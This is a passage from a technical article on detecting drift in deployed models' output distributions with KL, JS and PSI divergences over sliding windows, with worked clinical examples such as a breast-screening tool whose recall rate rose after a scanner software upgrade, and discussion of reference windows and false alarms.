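# Detecting drift in a model's outputs with divergence measures over sliding windows, and controlling false alarms

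## Why a model's outputs are monitored when the right answers are not known

Output monitoring lets a team watch a deployed machine-learning model without knowing which of its predictions are right. Over a few hundred cases, a model that classifies or scores them produces an output distribution, which is how often it gives each class or range of scores. The team compares the distribution over an earlier set of cases, the reference window, with the distribution over a recent set, the current window. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) or Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, two measures from information theory that equal zero for identical distributions and increase as the distributions become more different. Drift is a real change in the distribution over time, whether or not it does any harm. It is hard to distinguish from chance variation, because two samples from an unchanged process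 rarely match exactly.

A breast-screening tool in Scotland illustrates the kind of change that monitoring outputs can detect. The tool scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer, and a score above a threshold counts as a recommendation to recall the woman for further tests. Researchers ran it on about 56,000 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019, a period when four of the region's five mammography units received a routine software upgrade, at different dates, while the AI model stayed the same. After the upgrade, the share of women the tool would have recalled each month roughly tripled, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed between 2.5% and 8% throughout.

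The case has since become a standard warning. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, says that the recall rate tripled to nearly 50% of studies at a site that had put the tool into use. That version merges two findings. The recall rate was nearly half over the whole period at the vendor's preset threshold, and it tripled at a threshold calibrated for the site. The evaluation was also retrospective, so no patient was recalled on the tool's advice. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened, correctly describes it as retrospective.

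Suppose a monitor had tracked only the tool's recommendations, with no cancer diagnoses to check them against. On a unit with 250 examinations a month, a 10% recall rate gives about 25 recalls, and chance moves that count by about 5 in a typical month. After the upgrade, the count would have been near 75. One month would have been enough to detect the change, long before follow-up of those women was complete. The count would not have shown whether the extra recalls included extra cancers, or what had caused them. The researchers found the cause by reading the technical data stored in each image's header and matching the jumps to the software version. The monitor would also have missed the problem with the vendor's original threshold, because a recall rate that has been far too high since the first day does not differ from earlier rates.

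### Why the right answers are missing

In cancer screening, the right answer for a case (its label, or ground truth) arrives years late. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on NHS records in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, following each woman for up to 39 months to catch cancers that the original screen had missed. They could not wait that long when they ran the system silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, so they used the recall rate, the share of women flagged for further tests, as a stand-in for accuracy. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team changed the system's threshold based on these rates. Cancers found during the same screening round later indicated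 that the system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had on the older records.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model that handles 300 cases a day and a detector that monitors its precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. When labels were available instantly, the detector raised an alert soon after performance began to decline. Even a week's delay in the labels made the alert come several simulation steps later. With delays of months or years, which are normal for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alert within the simulated period.

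Labels also cost money, because someone qualified has to review each case. Even when they are free, most carry little information about missed disease. In the London deployment, screening detected cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women, or about one in 127. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a cheaper substitute in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's predictions. The extraction also makes mistakes, so a disagreement may come from an error in either the extracted diagnosis or the prediction. This scheme can't be used if no radiologist writes a report. For AI that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI has passed as normal.

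Labels are especially hard to interpret when a model's predictions have changed the outcomes they record. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it book early follow-up appointments for the patients it flags. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra care, and the appointments prevent half of those returns. The records then show 20 readmissions, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, appears to be 20%, although it would be 40% without the extra care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses the same problem with a sepsis alert that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner,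 which changed the outcome it was predicting. Verification bias is an older, related problem, in which a test result determines who gets the biopsy that would confirm or refute it.

Outputs have none of these delays, because the model produces one for every case immediately and at no extra cost. However, the output distribution can change even when the model and the hospital's population have not, since clinicians may start to consult a tool only for their difficult patients. Few clinical teams have written about monitoring outputs. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods in enough detail to include, and six of those monitored outputs. The methods were mostly simple, such as tracking how often a model raised its flag, the average predicted risk each week, or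 the share of time a sleep classifier assigned to each sleep state.

### What each kind of shift does to the outputs

A deployed model that nobody retrains maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule, so its output distribution depends only on the inputs it receives, not on the correct labels. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of output monitoring follow from this.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, sort changes in the data into three types. One is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Rotalinti and colleagues classify the mammography upgrade as covariate shift because the women were similar but their images were different. The relation between pixels and cancer may also have changed, however, since the same tumour now produces different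 pixels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, use the narrower term acquisition shift. Covariate shift changes the output distribution only if the model responds to whatever has changed in the inputs.

Label shift is a change in how common the condition is, while sick patients go on looking like sick patients and healthy ones like healthy ones. Seasonal flu is the example that Dolin and colleagues give. Here the effect on a yes-or-no model has a simple form. If a fraction π of patients have the disease, then

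share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity),

where sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags and specificity the share of healthy patients it leaves alone. Take a flu model with both at 90%. When prevalence rises from 5% to 20%, the flagged share rises from 14% to 26%. The output distribution has moved a long way, and the model is exactly as good at telling flu from other illness as it was in summer.

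Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from a patient's records, and a new guideline lowers the level of HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar, at which doctors make the diagnosis. The same patients come in and the model gives them the same scores. Some of the people it scores as healthy now count as diabetic, so it misses more cases than before, and its output distribution has not moved at all. (Rotalinti and colleagues also file a change to the model's own decision threshold under concept drift. That does move the outputs, because it changes the rule.)

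Real events usually cause more than one type of shift. A sepsis alert that prompts early treatment can change patients' physiology, the tests clinicians order and the relationship between the two, all in the same month. Even when only one type of shift occurs, it can be impossible to identify from the outputs alone. A scanner upgrade and a true rise in cancer both increase the recall rate, but they require opposite responses. Roschewitz and colleagues correct for new scanners by mapping the new scores back onto the old distribution, which assumes that the prevalence of disease has stayed roughly the same. If cancer had really become more common, this correction would push some of the additional patients back below the threshold. The researchers therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown.

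### The monitoring loop

Output monitoring is a repeating process that starts with collecting the outputs. The log should hold each score with its date, site, device and software version, because nobody could have traced the mammography jumps without the device and software version. Pooling all the scores can also hide such jumps, because four sudden jumps on four different dates look like a gradual rise in a regional total.

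The next step is to summarise the outputs in a window as a distribution, either by class (recall or no recall) or by score range. Score ranges show more because they also capture changes that don't cross the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and a typical score gradually rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the proportion of cases in each class barely changes.

The monitor then compares the distribution of outputs with a reference distribution and summarizes the difference as one number, such as a KL or JS divergence (the next section gives the formulas). Someone has to choose the reference, and a fixed early period will give different results from last month's outputs.

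The monitor then applies a threshold to that number to determine when people should investigate. This threshold is separate from the one the model uses to select patients for recall. Feng and colleagues give the standard form from industrial quality control. A chart statistic summarises the evidence at each time t, and an alert goes out the first time the statistic exceeds a control limit.

The remaining step is to investigate, and software helps least with this. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources from research and industry and found that tools largely automate detection and notification, while people still do much of the configuration, diagnosis and repair. Finding the root cause was the most frequently reported difficulty. For clinical models, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance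 has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then reviewing how staff assign diagnoses. The first check needs labels, so a hospital can use an alert on outputs to decide when to spend its limited budget for expert review. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests using the rate of flagged abnormalities for this purpose between full audits.

### False alarms, harmless-change alerts and missed failures

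An alert can be unwelcome for two reasons. A false alarm occurs by chance when the distribution has not changed. A harmless-change alert responds to a real change, such as the winter rise in flu, that has not made the model less accurate or less safe. People often call both false positives, which obscures that they need different remedies. Larger windows reduce false alarms because they reduce sampling noise, but they make harmless-change alerts more likely, since with enough cases even a trivial change becomes detectable. Reducing those alerts requires knowledge of the clinic, such as the season or which scanner arrived last week.

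A missed failure is a loss of accuracy or safety that raises no alert. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, for example, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. Sometimes a failure is missed because the window has too few cases for the change to stand out from the noise. Adding cases would help then, but not under pure concept drift, where the outputs do not change. An alert also does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between indirect signals of this kind and actual performance "highly unpredictable".

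False alarms waste engineers' time, and engineers who stop reading alerts because of them will miss the real ones. Naveed and colleagues list badly set thresholds among the main challenges in the field because the resulting alerts wear people out.

Low-volume sites are prone to false alarms because each window contains few cases. Suppose a tool's true recall rate stays at 10%, and an alert is raised whenever the weekly rate reaches 20%. At a site with 250 cases a week, chance alone will trigger an alert in fewer than one week in 50,000. At a clinic with 20 cases a week, four recalls are enough to trigger one, which happens by chance in 13% of weeks, or about seven times a year. The clinic could require six recalls before it reacts, which would cut false alarms to roughly one in 90 weeks. But it would then have about a 42% chance, in any given week, of missing a tripling of the recall rate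 like the one in Scotland.

The obvious remedy is to wait for more cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that label-free methods tend to need a lot of them. Roschewitz and colleagues got stable results from 500 new cases and say many screening sites collect that number in days, but the clinic with 20 cases a week would need almost six months.

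## How KL divergence, JS divergence and PSI are computed from predictions

A recall rate describes a yes-or-no tool with one number, so a team can compare two months by comparing two percentages. Many models output several classes or a graded score, so the team must measure how much one list of percentages differs from another. KL divergence, JS divergence and the Population Stability Index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit-scoring models, all measure this difference starting from a table of counts.

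### From predictions to shares

The categories in the table are the model's classes or, if the model outputs a score, bins such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3. For the reference window and the current window, the team counts the cases in each category and divides each count by the number of cases in that window. The formulas use only the resulting two lists of shares, each of which adds up to 1.

Free-text outputs such as drafted reports and chatbot replies are almost all unique, so counting identical texts would be useless. Someone first has to sort the texts into a fixed list of categories, by hand, with rules or with a second model. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives an invented example of a banking chatbot that sorts customers' messages into five intents (balance, block card, transfer, billing and other). From one week of 5,000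 messages to the next, the share about balances rises from 25% to 33%, and three of the other shares fall. A hospital could similarly sort AI-drafted radiology reports into normal, non-urgent and urgent. However, the shares can change when the hospital updates the model that does the sorting, even if the drafts have not changed, and they will not change if the drafts become vaguer but stay in the same categories.

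### KL divergence and its two directions

Suppose a tool scores scans from 0 to 1. The reference window has 1,000 cases, of which 600 score below 0.1, 250 from 0.1 to 0.3, 100 from 0.3 to 0.6, and 50 above 0.6. The current window has 200 cases, with counts of 100, 50, 30 and 20 in the same ranges, so high scores have become more common.

Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Claude Shannon's definition of information, and the KL divergence takes its name from them. If rᵢ is the reference share of bin i and cᵢ is its current share, then

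KL(current‖reference) = Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / rᵢ),

where Σ means adding up over the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the terms for this direction, for the opposite one, and for PSI.

| Score | Reference share r | Current share c | c ln(c/r) | r ln(r/c) | (c − r) ln(c/r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.0912 | 0.1094 | 0.0182 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
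| 0.3–0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0608 | −0.0405 | 0.0203 |
| 0.6–1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0693 | −0.0347 | 0.0347 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.0390 | 0.0342 | 0.0732 |

(The totals come from unrounded terms.) Single terms can be negative, but the total cannot.

The article *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics presents the measure as an answer to the problem of discrimination, which is to tell which of two populations a sample came from. The ratio cᵢ/rᵢ is how many times as often a score falls in bin i under the current shares as under the reference shares, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the current cases. The average here is 0.039, which adds up to 7.8 over 200 cases, so the current shares make the observed scores e^7.8, or about 2,400, times as probable as the reference shares do. But the current shares come from those same 200 cases and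 would fit them better even if nothing had changed, so an alert threshold has to allow for this.

The two directions give 0.0390 and 0.0342 because each one averages over a different window. The difference is small here but can be large when a category is rare in one of the windows. For example, if a model normally labels 0.1% of images unreadable and a detector fault raises the share to 5%, KL(current‖reference) is 0.148 and KL(reference‖current) is 0.046. If the share fell from 5% to 0.1%, the two values would swap. Putting the current window first therefore makes the measure more sensitive to outputs that have newly appeared, while putting the reference window first makes it more sensitive to outputs that have vanished. Ba recommends putting the current window first by default, on the grounds that the purpose of monitoring is to detect whether cases have moved away from what the model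 was trained on. A team worried about outputs vanishing, such as when a tool stops flagging a rare disease, has reason to compute the other direction too.

### PSI

PSI avoids the choice by adding the two directions together, which simplifies to

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) ln(cᵢ / rᵢ).

In the example, PSI is 0.0390 + 0.0342 = 0.0732. No term can be negative, because cᵢ − rᵢ and the logarithm have the same sign. The last column of the table therefore shows which bins have moved most. Nearly half of the total comes from the top bin, which holds only 10% of current cases.

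*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name PSI to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. The formula is older. Statisticians call it the Jeffreys divergence, after Harold Jeffreys, who used it in the 1940s. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) shows that the "information value" credit analysts use to choose variables is the same formula, but it compares borrowers who repaid with borrowers who defaulted instead of comparing two windows.

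### JS divergence, and why two teams can report different "JS" figures

JS divergence is symmetric too, but it compares each window with the average of the two. If mᵢ = (cᵢ + rᵢ)/2, then

JS = ½ Σ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ / mᵢ).

In the example, the average shares are 0.55, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.075. The current window's KL divergence from this average is 0.0085, the reference window's is 0.0096, and the JS divergence is their mean, 0.0090.

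KL divergence and PSI have no upper limit, but JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693). The average mᵢ contains half of each window's share, so the ratio cᵢ/mᵢ is at most 2 and no logarithm in the sum exceeds ln 2. JS divergence reaches this limit when the windows have no category in common.

The maximum JS divergence is ln 2 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, which make every value larger by a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Tom, 2022) divides JS divergence by ln 2 to get a scale from 0 to 100% and calls the result "JS PSI". This is the same as using base-2 logarithms, so the extra name can cause confusion.

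The JS distance, the square root of the JS divergence, causes more confusion. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from January to March is never more than the distance from January to February plus that from February to March. The divergence lacks this property, which is a good reason to use the distance when comparing several periods with each other. But taking the square root also makes small values much larger. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a popular Python library, returns the distance, though this isn't clear from its name.

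So the same 1,200 predictions give four figures, each of which someone might report as "JS".

| Figure | Value in the example | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JS divergence, natural logarithms | 0.0090 | 0.693 |
| JS divergence, base-2 logarithms | 0.0130 | 1 |
| JS distance, natural logarithms | 0.095 | 0.833 |
| JS distance, base-2 logarithms | 0.114 | 1 |

A rule such as "alert when JS exceeds 0.1" raises an alert only on the last figure. A threshold copied from a paper or a vendor's manual is usable only if the reader knows the base of the logarithm and whether the threshold applies to the divergence or its square root.

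### Empty bins

Small windows often have empty bins. If the tool's scores still follow the reference shares exactly, the top bin, which has a true share of 5%, will be empty by chance in 36% of 20-case windows.

If a bin is empty in the reference window but has cases in the current one, KL(current‖reference) is infinite because computing it requires dividing by zero. KL(reference‖current) is infinite when the bin is empty in the current window but has cases in the reference one. PSI is the sum of both directions, so either kind of empty bin makes it infinite, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

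Teams usually work around the empty bin, and the result then depends on which fix they choose. Say the 20 cases fall 11, 6, 3 and 0 into the four bins. Potgieter and colleagues define PSI so that it leaves out any bin that is empty in the current window, which gives 0.034. Another common fix is to replace the zero share with a small constant. PSI is then 0.23 with a constant of 0.001, 0.34 with 0.0001, and 0.57 with one in a million. Bankers customarily use PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25, so the same data can indicate "no change" or "substantial change" depending on how the empty bin is handled. Adding half a case to each bin of the current window gives 0.067. This choice is at least defensible, because the correction shrinks as the window grows.

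Tom rightly calls leaving out the term "dubious", since it discards the bin that changed most. Teams can also merge neighbouring bins until none is empty. Tom objects that bins that work for one sample may fail on the next, and a team that keeps re-merging them is no longer computing the same measure from week to week.

JS divergence needs no correction for empty bins because it compares each window with the average of the two, which is zero only where both are empty. A bin that is empty in one window contributes half of the other window's share times ln 2. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) presented this as an advantage of its new measures, which did not require the two distributions to cover the same outcomes. Ba recommends JS as the default whenever some categories are small.

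For the 20 cases above, the JS divergence is 0.022. Everyone who computes it will get the same value, because JS doesn't need the arbitrary constant. But it is still affected by noise, and 0.022 is more than double the 0.0090 from the earlier example, in which 200 cases showed twice the usual share of top scores.

### Choosing the bins

A team can fix its bin edges in advance, for example at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, or set them at the reference window's quantiles so that each bin holds an equal share of reference cases. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, banks often use quantiles, sorting customers by predicted risk of default into groups of similar size.

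Quantile bins guarantee that no reference bin is empty or nearly empty. This helps with screening tools, where most scores are close to zero and many fixed bins would hold almost nothing. But if a model gives thousands of cases the same score, no set of edges will divide them into ten equal groups, and Tom reports running into this often with skewed data. The edges also depend on the reference window, so when the team replaces that window, the edges move and old PSI values are no longer comparable with new ones. Swapping the two windows can change the result too, even though the formula is symmetric, because the edges then come from the other window.

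In medicine, the main drawback of bins with equal numbers of scans is that they can hide changes in the cases the tool is meant to find. Suppose 2% of scans score above the recall threshold, and this doubles to 4% while all other scores keep their proportions. With ten quantile bins, the high scores share the top bin with many unremarkable scans, so that bin grows only from 10% to 11.8% and PSI is 0.0035. With just two bins, split at the threshold, PSI is 0.0143, about four times as large. It therefore makes sense to put one bin edge at the threshold on which clinicians act, however the team bins the rest of the range.

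Using too few bins hides changes. Merging bins can never raise a divergence, and a single bin makes it zero. In the four-bin example, using one bin for scores below 0.3 and another for scores above it lowers PSI from 0.073 to 0.064. The loss is small only because the merged bins happened to move in the same direction. If the tool's scores had moved from just above 0.3 to nearly 1, the two bins would have shown no change. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise testing the ungrouped values as well, since these can start to shift while the groups still look stable.

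Sudjianto and Burakov warn that overly fine bins can produce high values that reflect little besides sampling noise. With 20 equally likely bins and 40 cases, a typical window will have two or three empty bins, and most of the others will have counts well above or below the expected two.

All three measures ignore the order of the bins, however the bins are chosen. Shuffling the rows of the table above would leave their totals unchanged, so a move from the lowest bin to the next one up counts the same as a move to the highest bin, provided the shares are the same. Tom illustrates this with three pairs of distributions, each pair having half of its categories in common. The rescaled JS divergence is 50% for every pair, while a measure based on cumulative shares, which depends on how far the scores have moved, gives 25%, 50% and 75%. Where that distance matters, as it does with risk scores,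 a team can plot the average score next to the divergence.

### For small changes the three measures are nearly the same

The values in the example, 0.039 for KL divergence, 0.009 for JS divergence and 0.073 for PSI, look like three different verdicts. They mostly differ in scale. For small changes, each measure is close to a constant times the chi-squared distance,

χ² = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)² / rᵢ.

The derivation is short. Let dᵢ be the relative change in bin i, so that cᵢ = rᵢ(1 + dᵢ). Then χ² = Σ rᵢdᵢ², and because both lists of shares add up to 1, Σ rᵢdᵢ = 0. For small d, ln(1 + d) is approximately d − d²/2. Putting this into the formula for KL divergence and dropping the higher powers gives

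KL(current‖reference) = Σ rᵢ(1 + dᵢ) ln(1 + dᵢ) ≈ Σ rᵢ(dᵢ + dᵢ²/2) = ½χ².

KL divergence in the opposite direction is also approximately ½χ², so PSI, the sum of the two, is approximately χ². JS divergence compares each window with the average of the two, which halves every difference and so divides χ² by four. Each window's KL divergence from the average is therefore about ½ × ¼χ² = ⅛χ², and so is their mean, the JS divergence.

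The result extends beyond these three to other f-divergences, which are measures of the form Σ rᵢ f(cᵢ/rᵢ), where f is convex and equals zero at 1. *Generalized Symmetric Divergence Measures and Metric Spaces* (2011) uses the same kind of expansion to prove that all smooth f-divergences approach f″(1)/2 times χ², and *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives the same limit. The constants assume natural logarithms. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) writes the constant for KL divergence as ½ log e, which is ½ in natural units and 0.72 in base 2. *Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) notes that χ² is an upper bound on the KL divergence, while ½χ² is only an approximation and may be too high or too low.

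The table shows how small a change has to be for the approximations to be accurate. It compares them with the exact values for the chatbot's five intents, the four score bins, and the label for unreadable images, whose share rose from 0.1% to 5%. KL divergence is computed with the current distribution first.

| Change | KL (½χ²) | JS (⅛χ²) | PSI (χ²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot intents | 0.0185 (0.0193) | 0.0045 (0.0048) | 0.0365 (0.0386) |
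| Four score bins | 0.0390 (0.0458) | 0.0090 (0.0115) | 0.0732 (0.0917) |
| Rare label, 0.1% to 5% | 0.148 (1.20) | 0.016 (0.30) | 0.194 (2.40) |

For the chatbot, where the largest relative change is about a third, the approximation is within about 6%. For the score bins, one of which doubled, it is 18% to 27% too high. For the rare label it fails, even though the share moved by less than five percentage points. The approximation depends on the ratio of the two shares being close to 1 in every category, and here the ratio was 50.

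The choice of measure hardly matters in the first of these situations. For small changes, PSI is about eight times JS whether the change is real or due to chance. If a team sets each threshold to allow the same rate of false alarms, the factor of eight cancels and the two monitors raise nearly the same alerts. Ba reaches this conclusion for divergences in general. Sudjianto and Burakov recommend PSI over JS for monitoring because it is more sensitive, and this reasoning holds for large changes in sparse bins. Potgieter and colleagues propose monitoring χ² directly, since statisticians already know how it behaves in samples and it stays finite when a current bin is empty.

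The choice of measure matters when a rare category grows many times over. The surge in unreadable images is 3.8 times as large as the shift in the four score bins by KL divergence, 2.7 times as large by PSI and 1.7 times as large by JS divergence. KL divergence with the current window as the first argument therefore suits a team that wants new or rare outputs to stand out, while JS divergence suits one that wants a few odd cases to count for less. The usual warning that one sparse bin can dominate PSI applies to surges like this one, where the rare label contributes 99% of the total, but applies less to ordinary fluctuations. Sudjianto and Burakov illustrate the warning with an income bracket that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of defaulting borrowers, but this adds only 0.006 to PSI.

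Some measures are designed to be tuned for rare categories, such as the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order that includes KL divergence at order 1. Ba recommends orders below 1 for drift in rare categories, but in Ba's simulations of such drift, with 1,000 cases in each window, order 2 detected a small change 31% of the time and KL divergence 16%. Until someone resolves this contradiction, it is simpler to chart the counts of an important rare class separately than to look for a divergence that is sensitive to it.

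Hospital data offer some support for JS as a general-purpose choice. In *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) examined five drift measures, including JS, on a Brazilian registry of COVID-19 patients and an American database of intensive-care records, and singled out JS as effective. However, they measured drift in patients' records, not in a model's outputs. A few extreme laboratory values can distort some of the alternatives they considered, such as reconstruction errors and distances between cluster centres. Model scores between 0 and 1 leave little room for such extremes, so JS has less of an advantage there.

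## What the current window is compared with: a fixed baseline, the previous period or a moving average

A divergence measures how far the current window is from a reference window, so the choice of reference determines which changes a monitor can detect. After the software upgrade in the Scottish breast-screening data, the share of women the tool would have recalled tripled and stayed high. A monitor that compares each month with the period before the upgrade would show a high divergence every month from then on, but if it used the previous month as the reference, the divergence would be high once and then fall, even though the recall rate was still three times its earlier level.

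### Four ways to supply the reference

With a fixed reference, the team stores the share of outputs in each category, usually from the model's validation or its first months in use, and compares every later window with it. Dolin and colleagues frame clinical monitoring this way, as testing post-deployment data against pre-deployment data. After an alert, the monitor keeps alerting until the outputs return to their old distribution or someone replaces the reference. Chance errors in the reference also persist. If a tool flags 10% of cases in the long run but happened to flag 13% of the 200 reference cases, every later window is compared with a rate that is three percentage points too high.

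When the reference is the previous period, the team stores only the last window's shares and replaces them with each new window's. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, describe a continuous version in which two adjacent windows of equal size move forward together. After a sudden change, the divergence peaks when the boundary between the windows reaches the change, then returns to its usual level once the change has passed through the reference window. The team doesn't need to reset anything after an alert, but if it overlooks the alert, it may not get another until the outputs change again.

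A moving-average baseline uses several past periods. For example, a team might store the last six monthly distributions and compare the current month with their average, then add the current month and drop the oldest. Averaging monthly shares gives every month the same weight, which can mislead at small sites. If a tool flags 10 of 100 cases in one month and 6 of 20 in the next, the mean of the two rates is 20%, but the rate over all 120 cases is 13%. Adding up the counts before calculating the shares avoids this problem.

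An exponentially weighted average needs only one stored list, which the team updates after each comparison:

new reference = (1 − λ) × old reference + λ × current shares,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest month counts for 20% of the reference, the one before it for 16%, and so on. If the outputs jump and stay at the new level, the gap between them and the reference shrinks by a fifth each month. After five months, a third of the gap remains but only about a tenth of the divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the gap. With either kind of average, a team can keep flagged windows out of the reference until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise a fault gradually becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal.

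In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) define temporal stability as agreement between a model's current predictions and moving averages of its past ones. In their study of three chest X-ray models, however, they compared each month with the one before, and using a moving average was still only an aim. Their monthly figures therefore don't show how far the outputs had moved in total since the 2019 reference period.

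### How a moving reference absorbs slow drift

Suppose a tool's positive rate is 5% when the team sets the reference, then rises by half a percentage point a month to 11% a year later. The JS divergence between 5% and 5.5% is 0.000063. Between 5% and 11% it is 0.0063, a hundred times as large. The last monthly step, from 10.5% to 11%, gives only 0.000033. Because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, a change of twelve equal steps produces about 144 times the divergence of a typical single step.

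A monitor that compares each month with the previous one will almost certainly miss this rise. At a site with 1,000 cases a month, random variation typically moves the difference between two monthly rates by about one percentage point, twice the real monthly increase.

Averages do better because they lag further behind the current month. The mean of the previous k months is centred (k + 1)/2 months back, and the lag of an exponentially weighted average settles at 1/λ months. The table shows the comparison at the end of the year, using the true rates without sampling noise.

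| Reference | Reference rate | JS divergence from the current 11% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at the start | 5% | 0.0063 |
| Exponentially weighted, λ = 0.2 | 8.7% | 0.00077 |
| Mean of the previous six months | 9.25% | 0.00042 |
| Mean of the previous three months | 10% | 0.00013 |
| Preceding month | 10.5% | 0.000033 |

If the drift continued at the same pace for a second year, the gap between the current window and the fixed baseline would keep growing, while the gaps from the previous period and the moving average would stay constant.

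Another option is to leave a gap between the two windows. Comparing each month with the one three months earlier triples the difference in rates and makes the divergence about nine times as large. Process mining researchers have tried this when looking for changes in business workflows from event logs. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) warns that the gap size is hard to choose and that some settings miss changes. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) found that a method with a gap tended to report one gradual change as two, at its start and its end.

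Storing a fixed reference takes almost no space, so a team can compare each month's outputs with both the reference and the previous month's outputs. The comparison with the reference shows how far the outputs have moved in total, and the month-to-month comparison helps to date a sudden change.

### Seasons, accepted changes and resets

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of raising alerts for expected changes. In the earlier flu example, the share of patients the model flags rises from 14% in summer to 26% in winter. The JS divergence between those rates is 0.011, nearly twice what the slow drift reached in a year. A threshold low enough to catch that drift would therefore raise an alert for this harmless change every winter. Comparing with the preceding month doesn't solve the problem, because the rate changes quickly in autumn and spring.

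*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) calls the return of an old distribution reoccurring drift and distinguishes it from abrupt and slower changes. When a model's performance on health data falls in the same season each year, *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying such shifts, suggests season-aware thresholds or recalibration.

The simplest seasonal reference is the same period a year earlier. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tests this on simulated customers, some of whom really become less active. In a version with strong seasons that weakened over time, the false event rate was 8.3% for comparison of adjacent periods and 0.005% for year-on-year comparison. When the seasonal peak moved by four months over the simulated period, the rates were 28.7% and 0.23%. Year-on-year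 comparison usually found at least 90% as many real declines as adjacent comparison did, but in one variant it found 70% of the real declines while adjacent comparison found 86%.

Year-on-year comparison would also detect the slow drift described above, because the gap reaches six points over twelve months. But a new model has no previous year, a single month may contain few cases, and last winter may have been unusual. A team with several years of outputs can average the same month across them.

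Accepted changes need different treatment because they don't reverse. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation whose model predicts which chronic patients are likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023, its input monitor flagged a shift in patients' latest values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme. The laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March, and the shift was gradual because patients' stored values changed only when they were retested. A fixed reference from before March would keep triggering this alert indefinitely, even after the cause was known.

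The team can then reset the reference, but it should first check accuracy on a labelled sample of recent cases, because otherwise it may build a fault into the new reference. It should also keep the old reference. In the slow-drift example, a team that reset every three months would never see a gap of more than 1.5 points, and each reset might look reasonable on its own.

After an approved update to the model, the team can reset the reference more cleanly if it has kept the inputs from the reference window. It can run the new version on those cases and use the resulting output distribution as the new reference. Any difference between the old and new references then comes from the model, and later differences from the new reference come from changes in the cases or in how the hospital processes them. If the team has kept only the outputs, it has to wait for a new reference window to fill,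 and a change in patients during that time would be hard to separate from the effect of the update.

### Calendar windows, case counts and overlap

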